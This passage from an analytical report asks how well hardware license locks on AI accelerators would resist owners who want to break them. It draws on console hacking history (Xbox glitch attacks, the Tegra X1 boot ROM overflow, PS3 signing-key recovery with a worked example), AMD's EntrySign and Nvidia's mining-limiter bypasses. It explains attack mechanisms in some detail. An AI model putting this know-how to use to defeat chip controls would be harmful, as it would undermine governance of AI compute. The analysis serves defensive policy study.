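The hardest fault for any software defense to handle is one in the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. In 50 of Fraunhofer AISEC's attempts on the hardened MCUboot, such a fault made the processor jump out of the signature routine and end at an address with no valid code. However, an attacker who controls nearby memory could fill it with instructions that do nothing except lead to the malicious program, so that a jump to almost anywhere in that region would run the program. Fraunhofer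 AISEC concluded that software cannot fully prevent this attack and left the necessary hardware countermeasure to future research.

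## What do game consoles show about locks held by a hostile owner?

The RP2350 contest tested a lock for less than five months, whereas owners of game consoles attack the locks on their machines for years. This makes consoles the closest public precedent for a licensed AI chip. A console maker wants each machine to run only code that the maker has signed, but the owner has the machine at home, with plenty of time and nobody watching. The maker also sells millions of identical machines, so an attack that works on one usually works on the rest.

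Console makers lock their hardware for commercial reasons. Slides about the first Xbox from CHES (2002), a conference on cryptographic hardware, list game copying, cheating and the conversion of a subsidized console into an ordinary PC as things to prevent. Owners have their own reasons for breaking the lock, and in Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, the writer says he just wanted to run his own code on hardware he had bought. In 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee at a Microsoft talk compared securing a console to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory that still opens easily for anyone with the right key.

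### The Xbox 360 reset glitch

The Xbox 360, released in 2005, had software that was hard to attack. A small program called the hypervisor controls which other code may run. In I Code 4 Coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, a researcher who had long searched the hypervisor for flaws ranks it among the most secure code Microsoft has written. The hypervisor had one known bug, which affected two early versions of the system software. Microsoft fixed the bug and blocked those versions, so attackers needed a way to make the console accept old software.

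They found one by timing the console. According to course slides from the University of Arizona, the console compared a 16-byte hash with the correct value, and the comparison took measurably longer when a guessed byte was right. An attacker could therefore find the hash one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Guessing all 16 bytes at once could have taken up to 256^16 guesses, a 39-digit number. No other major exploit appeared for three years after this attack. Most people in the hobby thought glitching would be too difficult or too expensive.

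In August 2011 a hacker called GliGli got the Xbox 360 to run altered code. His account, published by Free60, explains that during start-up each loader computes a hash of the next one and compares it with a stored value. The attacker puts an altered loader in the console's flash memory, so the hashes differ and the console should stop. Shortly before the comparison, the attacker slows the processor, on the original model to less than a hundredth of its normal speed, so that each step lasts longer and is easier to target. The attacker then sends a pulse down the processor's reset line that is too short to restart it but long enough to disrupt its operation. The comparison wrongly returns a match, and the console runs the altered loader.

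A pulse worked about one time in four. The altered code usually started within 30 seconds on the original model, but it could take a few minutes on the slimmer 2010 model, where GliGli could not slow the processor nearly as much.

A small management chip in the console restarted a failed start-up five times and then stopped. Nothing checked a signature on the chip's firmware, so the attackers were able to rewrite it to retry forever. With a one-in-four chance per try, at least one of five tries would have succeeded 76% of the time anyway. But the limit would have slowed the earlier search for the right moment to send the pulse, because almost every pulse fails during that search.

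About ten years later, an engineer found that GliGli's explanation was slightly wrong. He reports in Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details* that the pulse could corrupt the instruction that moved the result from one register to another, leaving a zero in the second register. It could not alter the comparison instruction that came next or the branch after it. The console's code treated zero as "the hashes match". If the designers had used a long bit pattern for a match, this fault would probably have failed.

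### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft could not block the weak loader on slim consoles it had already sold, because that loader didn't check the fuses that revoke old software. An owner could always reinstall it, which is why GliGli called the hack unpatchable.

Microsoft had more success on the original model. A system update gave those consoles the slim model's two-part loader, which stopped the fast version of the attack. ConsoleMods' *Xbox 360:RGH* still lists the last system version on which the fast version works. Owners of updated consoles had to use the slower attack, and Positive Labs' engineer recalls that for almost six years a successful start could take several minutes. Microsoft also omitted the contact points that showed how far the start-up had got from later circuit boards, but attackers reached one of those signals with spring-loaded adapters.

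*Implementing Electrical Glitching Attacks* (Giller, 2015) reports that Microsoft also began banning modified consoles from Xbox Live, its online service. This penalty didn't depend on the lock. Owners responded with an add-on called DemoN, which helped them avoid the bans.

### From laboratory attack to cheap part

GliGli's attack needed a programmable logic board, some soldering and a lot of patience, but other people soon took over most of that work. On August 29, 2011, Savannah copied GliGli's text to a Taiwanese forum in *Reset Glitch Hack* (2011). Within twenty minutes, a reader replied that sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, already had half-finished boards marked for cracking the Xbox 360.

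These boards were an early form of modchip, a small circuit soldered into a console to defeat its lock. A group called Team Xecuter developed more reliable ones but lost buyers to a cheaper Chinese product, the X360ace. When the most popular version of the logic chip sold out, some Chinese manufacturers used a different version, hid it under tape and stuck a plastic imitation of the popular one on top.

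In or after 2021, someone posted detailed circuit diagrams of the slim consoles in a modding chat group. The diagrams revealed a way to slow the processor far more than before, which made altered code start almost at once. Positive Labs' engineer then rewrote the firmware of the console's own management chip to send the pulse itself, so an owner no longer needs a modchip and little more than some wiring is required. The engineer could afford every kind of Xbox 360 board for his experiments because a whole used console cost around $30.

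The Nintendo Switch, which has an Nvidia-designed processor, went through a similar change. After Nvidia fixed the boot ROM flaw that had made the first Switches hackable, sellers released modchips in 2020 that glitch the processor of later models as it starts. Hobbyists later wrote software that does the same job on a general-purpose microcontroller board costing a few dollars. Installing one takes neat soldering but no understanding of the attack.

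For a licensed accelerator, the most worrying part of the console record is probably how easy an attack becomes to repeat. The estimates in research papers describe the first success, by experts who had to study the chip from scratch. By the ten-thousandth unit, the attack takes only a small board and a technician's time.

### The defenses of the Xbox One

*Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), by a Microsoft security engineer, says that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but that nobody had done this to the Xbox One or Sony's PlayStation 4 in nearly six years on the market. Microsoft had designed a custom processor with AMD for the Xbox One, on the assumption that nothing the processor reads from flash, the hard disk or even main memory can be trusted.

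Microsoft could also replace almost every layer of the software. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of Markus Gaasedelen's talk on his attack, explains that each layer has its own signatures and protections. The keys change from version to version, so an attacker who breaks one version can't decrypt or run the next. A commenter on Hacker News mentions an earlier exploit, Collateral Damage, that let people copy games off the console, so its "unhackable" reputation was never quite accurate. But that kind of exploit does not reach the root of trust.

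The exception was the boot ROM of the security processor. It holds about 19 kilobytes of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, and Microsoft reviewed it heavily. The most detailed written account of its defenses is The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blog's retelling of the talk, so its numbers are secondhand:

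- The boot ROM pauses for a random time at 37 points. Of the roughly 300,000 instructions the chip executes in this stage, about half are pauses.
- Thirteen checkpoints confirm that the steps have run in the right order, and the chip resets if they have not.
- A memory protection unit, a circuit that limits which addresses a piece of code may use, divides memory into 12 regions. Code that an attacker takes over in one region can't touch the others.
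- The owner can't slow the clock or pulse a reset line, as on the Xbox 360, and fuses switch off the diagnostic codes that would show how far the start-up has got.

These are the defenses of the previous section (random delays, repeated checks, detection of skipped steps) in a product that sold by the million.

### The double glitch

The CyberSec Guru reports that Gaasedelen started work in early 2024 and had never glitched hardware before. He first measured the chip's power use to work out roughly what it was doing. His first useful fault hit the step where the chip reads the fuse that disables the diagnostic codes. With the codes back, he could follow the start-up stage by stage. Bittner and colleagues had used the same weakness on the Tegra X2, where a fault re-enabled a factory loader that a fuse had switched off.

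The finished attack, which Gaasedelen calls Bliss, needs two voltage drops in a single start-up. The first drop interrupts the loop that sets up the memory protection unit, so the chip never turns the unit on. Without this step, he would have been confined to one region of memory. The second drop hits a routine that copies the start of the next loader out of flash memory. The owner controls the flash contents, and Gaasedelen had filled that part with his own data. The drop prevents the routine from restoring the processor's registers properly when it finishes, so the processor takes the address of its next instruction from his data and starts running his code.

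At that point the chip has not checked any signature or derived any keys. The attacker can decrypt every later stage of the firmware, change it, and skip the checks on it. The Xbox One required two signatures of different types on its firmware, but they did not stop the attack. An m-of-n license check later in the start-up would have failed too.

Each fault succeeds about 1% of the time, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so both succeed together about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right settings took from 100,000 to millions of restarts, which wore out several flash chips. Switching off memory protection changed the timing of the second fault, so Gaasedelen had to search for the right timing again.

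The CyberSec Guru reports that the tuned attack takes one to 30 minutes to succeed. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the console would have to make about ten attempts a second to fit that range, giving an average wait of about 17 minutes. That rate is plausible for an attack so early in the start-up, but the two figures come from different retellings, and tuning may have improved the odds.

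Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because the boot ROM is part of the silicon. Pure Xbox quotes Gaasedelen as saying, "if we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything."

The attack works only on the original 2013 model, not the later One S and One X, and it may not work on every original. The CyberSec Guru says Microsoft had turned on glitch monitors inside the chip by the end of 2014, and a Hacker News commenter who followed the talk says the monitors were not fully debugged when the first units shipped. Weston (2018) says in *Hardening With Hardware*, a set of Microsoft slides, that the One X has glitch protection. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the step that decides whether the monitors are on, but he has no plans to try.

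Chen's 2019 account therefore holds up fairly well. The attack came through the power supply, which the owner also controls, on units that shipped without working monitors. It did not exploit a weakness in how the design handled the flash, disk and memory, all of which were treated as untrusted. An accelerator maker could make the same mistake if it had to deliver a license lock quickly and planned to enable some of the protections in a later revision.

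### How the two attacks compare

| | Xbox 360 reset glitch | Xbox One double glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Time from launch to attack | About 6 years | About 12 years |
| Expected attempts at each start | 4 | About 10,000 |
| Wait at each start | Under 30 seconds to a few minutes | 1 to 30 minutes |
| Parts for each console | A cheap logic board, later almost nothing | A cheap microcontroller and a few common parts |
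| Models affected | All models on sale in 2011 | Early units of the 2013 model |
| Early spread | Boards on sale within days | A hobbyist reproduces one of three faults |

Microsoft's defenses multiplied the expected number of attempts by about 2,500, but the owner's wait grew only from minutes to at most half an hour. That delay would hardly matter to the owner of a data center, because accelerators can run for weeks between restarts and thousands of them can make attempts at the same time.

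The defenses did more to slow the search for attacks and their spread. Hackaday's *Run unsigned code on any Xbox* (2011) pointed readers straight to GliGli's working release of the Xbox 360 attack. After Gaasedelen's talk, TechSpot reported only speculation that someone might turn Bliss into a modchip. In *Achieving Bliss Part 1*, the hobbyist Torus describes working on Bliss almost continuously since the recording of the talk came out in March 2026, but this first report covers only the fault that restores the diagnostic codes. That is slow progress, though the first copy of a difficult attack is usually the hardest, and the Xbox 360 attack became much easier over ten years.

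Twelve years is also a poor measure of how strong the lock was. If Gaasedelen started in 2024, the break took one person with no glitching experience about two years. He used AI extensively to write emulators of the boot ROM and the devices around it, so that he could simulate attacks before trying them. AI models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the next search of this kind should take less time.

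After the talk, Hacker News users argued about why nobody had managed it earlier. Some thought few people had cared, because most Xbox One games also run on a PC and Microsoft offered a developer mode in which owners could run their own software. One commenter recalled a Microsoft developer describing that mode as a deliberate way to separate hobbyists from pirates. Others replied that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break its successor and couldn't. Both explanations may well be true, but the comments are anonymous and there is no good way to tell how much each mattered.

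The developer mode suggests that if ordinary users can get licenses quickly and cheaply, most of the people capable of breaking the lock will have no reason to. The owners who still have a reason will be those an authority has refused, and some of them will be rich.

### Where accelerators are easier to defend

Accelerators are easier to inspect than consoles. Microsoft could not inspect consoles in millions of homes, but a large training run takes place in a few buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of the chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips have been altered and inspectors examine *k* of them, they find at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With one chip in ten altered, 30 inspections give a 96% chance. An owner who wants a large unlicensed training run has to alter most of the chips, so a few inspections would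 be enough to find one.

Inspection works only if the alteration leaves something to see and the inspectors can get in. A modchip is easy to spot, but the latest Xbox 360 method leaves only some wires and a changed firmware image. A government that has seized or smuggled chips will not admit inspectors.

The price of an accelerator also keeps amateurs away. Gaasedelen could risk his test boards because an Xbox 360 costs less than a restaurant meal for two. A current AI accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, and few hobbyists will risk destroying one by experimenting on it. The high price also lets the manufacturer spend more on protection than Microsoft could on a subsidized console.

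Accelerator makers can also learn from twenty years of console attacks. One Hacker News commenter lists defenses that chip designers have added in response, including boot code in languages that allow mathematical proofs of correctness, glitch detectors, and pairs of processors that run the same instructions and compare results. Another says that Nvidia's newer chips run their recovery modes on several separate processors that check one another. Nvidia has published little about this, so it is hard to know how many of these defenses an H100 or a Rubin chip contains.

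The authority also has the advantage of being able to tell chip generations apart. According to a Hacker News summary of the talk, a console modified with Bliss could hide its altered software from Microsoft's servers but could not hide that it was a 2013 model. An authority that learned of a similar flaw in one generation of accelerators could shorten the licenses for that generation, or require inspections before renewing them. Either measure would burden honest owners and would not affect chips that no longer need a license, but it would limit the damage from a class break.

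### Where accelerators are harder to defend

Console makers have leverage that a license authority lacks, because people buy consoles to play new games, and new games often require the latest system software. An owner who stays on an old, breakable version gives up those games, and one who gets caught loses online play. The Xbox One's changing keys protect future software in the same way. But an accelerator's owner mostly needs the chip to multiply matrices, which it can already do on the day of purchase. If the owner gets one working version of the firmware to run without the license check, the maker can withhold little except repairs, newer drivers and future sales.

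The reward for unlocking AI chips is also much larger. Unlocking a console saves its owner the price of some games, a few hundred or perhaps a thousand dollars over its life, while unlocking an accelerator that its owner can't otherwise use recovers the chip's whole value. GliGli and Gaasedelen relied mainly on their own time to attack consoles. An owner of 10,000 locked chips, at an assumed $30,000 each, could easily justify spending $10 million on a laboratory to recover $300 million.

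A state that wants the computing power for military or strategic reasons might pay even if the sum made no commercial sense. It could employ fifty people with Gaasedelen's skills, buy the lasers and microscopes that he did without, and sacrifice a few hundred chips. It could also steal internal documents. Even without an intelligence service, console attackers obtained the Xbox 360 circuit diagrams and leaked boot ROM source code from a related Tegra chip, and both saved them a lot of work.

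Attackers have less time to profit from breaking a lock on an AI chip than one on a console, which helps the defender. An accelerator might be useful for about five years, so a lock that lasted twelve years, as the Xbox One's did, would still hold when the chip was obsolete. But by some accounts, few people were trying to break the Xbox One for a long part of that time. The two years Gaasedelen needed are probably a better estimate of how long a determined attacker would take, and a funded team could be faster. On a chip with a five-year life, a two-year attack leaves three years of unlicensed use.

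Outsiders would also be less likely to hear about a broken accelerator lock. GliGli published his attack while the Xbox 360 was still on sale, so Microsoft could respond with a system update and changes to later boards. Some console hackers keep exploits secret until the manufacturer stops selling the machine, according to the Hacker News discussion. A company or state that had unlocked its accelerators would have a much stronger reason to stay quiet, since publicity would bring inspectors and a revised chip. Several years without a public break would therefore be weaker evidence that an accelerator's lock is secure than it was for the Xbox One.

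## Can a firmware flaw remove the restriction without touching the hardware?

For most of the Xbox 360's life, unlocking one meant opening it and soldering something inside. A firmware flaw makes that work unnecessary. Someone has to find the bug in the code that enforces the license and write a program to exploit it, but only once, and copying the program to another chip or giving it to another owner costs almost nothing. This makes firmware exploits the most scalable way to defeat a license. If an owner spent $2 million on the search, the cost would be $200 per chip across 10,000 chips, or $20 per chip across 100,000.

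The bug can be outside the cryptography, in the code that reads the license. The owner supplies the license file, and the chip has to read it before checking the signature. The same is true of firmware images and commands from the host computer. All of this data comes from a possible attacker, and a mistake in the code that reads it may let the attacker take control of the processor.

How long a flaw lasts depends on where it is. Nobody can patch the boot ROM of a chip already sold, so a flaw there lasts as long as the chip is worth using. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that an older generation of accelerators stays useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. The manufacturer can fix firmware that loads after the boot ROM with a new release, but each chip stays vulnerable until it installs that release and its rollback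 counter blocks the old one.

### The boot ROM of the Tegra X1

The Tegra X1 is the Nvidia processor in the first Nintendo Switch consoles. Its boot ROM has a recovery mode for loading repair software over USB, which is supposed to accept only signed software. In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Katherine Temkin of the hacking group ReSwitched describes a flaw in this mode. When the connected computer asked for certain status information, the boot ROM should have sent only the few bytes it had. For some requests, it instead copied as many bytes as the computer had asked for, up to 65,535, into a much smaller space in memory.

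The excess data overwrote the stack, where a processor keeps the address it will return to when it finishes a routine. An attacker who controlled the copied data could choose that address and make the processor run any code. The boot ROM checked signatures only after receiving the whole command, and the attack took over before then. The boot ROM also lacked common defenses, such as a rule against running data as code. Temkin suggests these were left out to keep it small and simple.

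The attacker gained control before the chip blocked access to its secrets, so the attack also exposed the keys stored in the fuses. It required a USB connection at every start but no change to the console. Several people found the bug independently. *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, by another hacking group, fail0verflow, calls the bug obvious and says the console's own software could not detect the attack. The group had given Google 90 days' notice because some Android devices use Tegra chips, but someone else published the bug in April 2018, two days before the deadline.

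Nvidia could correct the boot ROM at the factory by programming small patches into fuses, but the fuse that marks a chip as ready for sale also blocks access to those patches. Temkin therefore could not propose a repair for devices already in customers' hands. Cisco (2018), which used the chip in some products, released an update that permanently disabled the vulnerable recovery mode. This helped customers who wanted to secure their equipment against others, but an owner who wanted to use the flaw would have declined the update.

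An accelerator's owner also owns the host computer that sends it commands. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, these include the driver's start-up message to the security processor. If the code that reads this message had a flaw like the Tegra's, an altered driver could exploit it every time each server started, without anyone needing physical access.

### AMD's microcode signatures

The second case is EntrySign, a flaw in AMD's Zen processors. These processors run microcode, a layer of internal instructions that AMD can patch after sale. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) explains that each patch carries a signature and a 2048-bit RSA public key. The processor hashes the key and compares the result with a 128-bit value stored at the factory. Storing a hash instead of the full key saves space, but it is safe only if nobody can find a second key with the same hash.

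AMD used a function called AES-CMAC for the hash. CMAC is designed for two parties who share a secret key and want to detect changes to their messages. It processes a message in 16-byte blocks, and for every block except the last, which gets slightly different treatment, it computes

*s*ᵢ = *E*(*K*, *s*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *m*ᵢ)

where *m*ᵢ is the block, *s*ᵢ is the running result, *E* is encryption with the secret key *K*, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. Anyone who knows *K* can calculate the running result at every point. After altering some blocks, that person can choose a later block that brings the running result back to its original value, and the final output will be the same. A proper hash function has no secret key, and knowing its intermediate values doesn't help anyone do this.

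Every processor has to hold *K* to check a patch, so reading it out of one chip lets an attacker defeat the check on every chip that shares it. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes a write-up by Google's researchers, who found that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was the example key printed in a US government standard for CMAC. AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4, so attackers didn't even need to extract it from a chip. With the key, the researchers could make new public keys that matched the stored value, as well as altered patches that matched a genuine signature.

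To exploit EntrySign, an attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, which its owner has. Google's team made arbitrary microcode patches for Zen 1 through Zen 4, according to its advisory on the oss-sec mailing list, and AMD added Zen 5 to its list of affected processors in April 2025. The flaw could defeat the feature that hides a cloud customer's data from the company running the server. A 2021 glitching attack on AMD's security processor needed an electrical fault at each start to get the attackers' own key accepted, whereas a forged EntrySign key passes the check without one.

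Google told AMD about the flaw in September 2024, AMD gave its customers a fix in December, and the two companies disclosed the flaw publicly on February 3, 2025. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function and puts the new check in place before the main processor cores can load a patch. But each machine has to get the fix through an update to its BIOS, the start-up firmware supplied by the computer's manufacturer. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (April 2026) warns that an operating-system update can't fully fix the problem and that machines without the BIOS update cannot load newer microcode. An owner who skips the fix therefore keeps the flaw but loses later microcode fixes, which matters to a cloud company but much less to someone whose chip would otherwise be locked.

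### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict how owners use its graphics cards. In February 2021 it launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because miners were buying cards that Nvidia wanted gamers to have. The card checked signatures on its firmware and driver to stop owners from removing the limiter.

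The limiter lasted less than a month before Nvidia broke it by accident. In March the company released driver 470.05 to developers and Windows testers, containing internal code that removed the limiter in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already in circulation. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the card accepted the driver because Nvidia's signature on it was genuine, and that nothing in the driver would ever expire. Luck limited some of the damage, because the driver was for Windows, while large miners preferred Linux, and other checks still worked, such as one for cards on the narrow connections that mining machines often use.

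On April 29, Nvidia released driver 466.27 with an updated limiter and made it the minimum version for cards shipping from mid-May. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guesses that Nvidia programmed one or two fuses so that new cards would run only newer firmware, which would reject older drivers. Cards already sold could still use the leaked driver.

Miners then found their own ways around the limiter. In August 2021, a partial bypass recovered about 70% of full mining speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* credits the bypass to a program called NBMiner, while TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* credits it to the mining company NiceHash. Another program used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency at the same time. On May 7, 2022, NiceHash announced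 a full bypass in a post that The Cryptonomist reproduced. It worked on every limited card except the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, which had a newer version of the limiter. NiceHash later got those two cards to 90% of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

The full bypass came about fourteen months after the limiter, in a new version of an ordinary mining program. It was a class break, and miners only had to download the program to use it. Developers built it even though each card earned only around $5 a day.

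The bypasses are only a partial precedent for licensing. The limiter had to recognize mining and slow only that, so miners could try to make it look like other work. A license switches the whole chip on or off, which Petrie expects to make it simpler to build. But the risk shown by the mistaken driver applies directly to licensing. A chipmaker's engineers need firmware without the restriction for testing, and if one signed copy gets out, it can remove the restriction on any chip in the field that accepts it.

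### Refusing the update

Unlike a phone's owner, the owner of a licensed chip may want to keep a security flaw, because it threatens the licensing authority rather than the owner. Suppose release 12 of the firmware has an exploitable bug and release 13 fixes it. A chip whose rollback counter stands at 12 or below will still run release 12. The counter goes up only if the owner installs something that raises it, and the manufacturer can't reach a chip with no network connection. Petrie warns that owners could exploit the flawed release on such chips indefinitely.

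Expiring licenses give the authority some leverage, because it can demand attestation that the chip's counter is at 13 before issuing the next license. If the owner refuses, the chip will halt when its current allowance runs out, in six to twelve days in Petrie's example. AMD's newer server processors already support a similar check. Their attestation report shows a cloud customer whether the EntrySign fix is in place.

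This works only until the owner has a working exploit. After that, the owner can run release 12, skip the license check and never ask for another license. If the exploit also reveals the chip's attestation key, as the Tegra flaw revealed the keys in that chip's fuses, the owner can send the authority a false statement that the chip runs release 13. An authority that uses attestation to enforce updates therefore has to keep the attestation key out of reach of the firmware it wants to replace.

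The harder case is an owner who learns of the flaw from the patch that fixes it. An engineer can compare release 13 with release 12, see what changed and work back to the bug. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call a patch "a roadmap to the bug" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a report from the AI company Anthropic. They gave the company's Mythos Preview model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them without help.

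So an owner could decline release 13, leave the chips idle for a few weeks while building an exploit for release 12, and then run them without licenses for as long as they last. The manufacturer could slow the comparison of the two releases by encrypting its updates so that only a chip can read them. An owner who had extracted the decryption key from one chip could still compare them. The authority would do better to get the fix onto as many chips as possible before announcing the flaw, but it can't do that with owners who inspect every update before installing it.

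### What AI systems can find

Few people used to have the skills to find such flaws, which protected a lot of mediocre firmware. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the AI model Mythos Preview to find flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. On one set of bugs in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, while an earlier model had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

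Most of these results started from source code, which Nvidia doesn't publish for its security firmware. But Mythos Preview could also take a compiled program stripped of its labels, reconstruct plausible source code and search that. Among other things, it found firmware flaws that gave the researchers full control of smartphones. The researchers withheld the details because the manufacturers had not yet fixed the flaws, so it is hard to compare those phones' firmware with an accelerator's.

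A flaw in EDK II, the open-source code beneath most server firmware, is closer to secure boot. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), Google's AI review system flagged it in May 2026, and Google's engineers used it to start an unsigned operating system with secure boot still on. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw from source code in September. The cause was a faulty length calculation, in public code since April 2008, that let network messages overflow a fixed space in memory, much like the mistake in the Tegra X1. On November 30, Anthropic warned in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines.

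AI systems are still less reliable on firmware when they have only the finished image and no device to test. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that searched the firmware of real embedded devices. They did best when they first identified open-source components in the image and studied their public code. Agents that looked for flaws without this step mostly produced guesses, and even the better method needed people to insist on proof. One agent asked its operator to buy a device so that it could check a finding, which the owner of an AI cluster would not need to do because they already have the devices.

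Defenders have the same tools as attackers and better access. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of agents that audits open-source roots of trust, including Caliptra, which is used in data-center chips. The agents get a short description of whom the chip should trust and which odd-looking code is a deliberate defense against glitching. Other agents then challenge each finding and try to reproduce it as a test. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs. Some of these would not let an attacker in on their own, because they are missing safeguards that matter only in combination with something else, such as a physical attack. The system has also checked more than 800 proposed code changes before release, over four months.

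Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can fix bugs before the code ships, though attackers may have the advantage during the transition. This seems right for licensed chips still in design but too optimistic for those already sold. The usual argument assumes that people install fixes, but the person who has to install the fix on a sold chip may be the attacker.

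The defender also has to stop looking for bugs in a boot ROM when the chip goes into production. In a test on 34 known Caliptra bugs, MacDonald and colleagues found 10 with one Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 17 with another, Gemini 4 Argon. A manufacturer that had relied on the first model would have shipped at least seven bugs that the second could find. Repeating the search helps, since most of the issues the first model found in five runs turned up only once. But a boot ROM from 2026 will still be in use when much better models are available to attack it.

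### Small code with a proof

One reply is to make the enforcing code so small that its authors can prove it correct. Formal verification means showing by mathematical argument, which a computer checks, that a program has a stated property for every possible input. In the Tegra case, the boot ROM should have copied

*n* = min(bytes requested, bytes available)

and the property to prove is that *n* never exceeds the size of the destination. A tester would try some of the 65,536 possible requests and might miss the bad ones. The proof covers all of them in one step, since *n* is at most the number of bytes available, and the programmer has made sure that those fit. If someone leaves out the "min", as the boot ROM's authors in effect did for some requests, the proof fails and the tool flags the line.

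Nvidia uses this approach. In 2018, the year the Tegra flaw became public, it began trying out SPARK, a programming language designed for such proofs, and it has since written some of its security-critical firmware in it. This is a serious response to the kind of bug that broke the Tegra X1, so the Tegra is a poor guide to Nvidia's newer chips. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the boot code on a Hopper or Rubin GPU has a proof, or exactly what the proof covers.

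A proof would have helped much less in the other two cases. AMD's code may have computed CMAC perfectly, but CMAC was the wrong choice. A proof would have exposed that mistake only if someone had specified that nobody must be able to find two keys with the same result. In the mining driver case, the mistake was publishing the wrong file. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, but 15 of the 34 known bugs that MacDonald and colleagues studied fell into categories such as missing permission checks and faulty signature verification. Caliptra's runtime firmware had accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was authorized. A proof can rule out such bugs too, but only if someone first states every permission rule correctly.

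Proofs also take a lot of work, so they suit thousands of lines of code better than millions. In Petrie's design, the license check and the meter would run in the accelerator's existing firmware. Even if the license check is proven correct, a bug in unverified code could overwrite its result, so the hardware has to isolate the check from that code, as the Xbox One's boot processor did by dividing up its memory. Petrie and Aarne would go further and put enforcement on a separate processor with an open design that outsiders can audit. They estimate that adding such hardware to all the leading accelerators might take one to four years.

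An open design would also let a government that doubts Nvidia rerun the proof on the code actually in the chip, and the proof is of little use to that government otherwise. The proof still assumes that the processor carries out each instruction as written, and a voltage glitch can make that assumption false.

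## How do signing keys escape, and what if the signature scheme weakens?

Even code that has been proven correct will run malicious firmware if the firmware has a genuine signature. Anyone who obtains the manufacturer's signing key can sign firmware that has no license check, and every chip that trusts the key will accept it. This is a class break that needs no glitch or bug. Someone with the licensing authority's key can write licenses instead. Companies usually keep such keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a sealed device that signs files on request and does not release the key. Keys have escaped anyway, and in the best-known case the key could be worked out from the company's own signatures.

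### The PlayStation 3

Sony signed the software for its PlayStation 3 console with ECDSA, a widely used scheme built on elliptic curves. Each signature is a pair of numbers, *r* and *s*, and the signer computes the second as

*s* = (*z* + *r*·*d*)/*k* modulo *n*

where

- *z* is the hash of the file;
- *d* is the private signing key;
- *k* is a secret number that the signer should choose afresh at random for every signature;
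- *r* comes from *k* through a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse;
- *n* is a fixed, public prime number. "Modulo *n*" means that only the remainder after division by *n* counts, and dividing by *k* means multiplying by the number whose product with *k* leaves a remainder of 1.

An attacker can see *z*, *r*, *s* and *n*, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, *d* and *k*. Collecting more signatures doesn't help, because each new equation brings a new *k*. But if the signer uses the same *k* twice, *r* is also the same both times, and the attacker has two equations in the same two unknowns:

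*s*₁·*k* = *z*₁ + *r*·*d*
*s*₂·*k* = *z*₂ + *r*·*d*

Subtracting the second from the first removes *d* and gives *k*. Putting *k* back into the first equation gives the private key:

*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂) modulo *n*
*d* = (*s*₁·*k* − *z*₁)/*r* modulo *n*

Suppose *n* = 101 and *r* = 5, with hashes *z*₁ = 20 and *z*₂ = 50 and signatures *s*₁ = 71 and *s*₂ = 74. Then *k* = (−30)/(−3) = 10. Next, (710 − 20)/5 = 138, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 101, so the key *d* is 37. As a check, *s*₁·*k* = 710 and *z*₁ + *r*·*d* = 205 both leave a remainder of 3. Sony's numbers were about 160 bits long, but a computer does the same calculation instantly.

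Sony's signing software used the same *k* for every signature. Members of fail0verflow, the group that later published a Tegra X1 exploit, announced this at the CCC's congress in December 2010. The signatures were inside encrypted files, so the group had first used other flaws to extract decryption keys from the console. The group released software tools but no keys. A few days later, George Hotz published the private key for the loader that checks the console's other loaders. Sony sued him and members of fail0verflow in January 2011. Hotz settled and agreed to leave Sony's products alone, but the key was already public.

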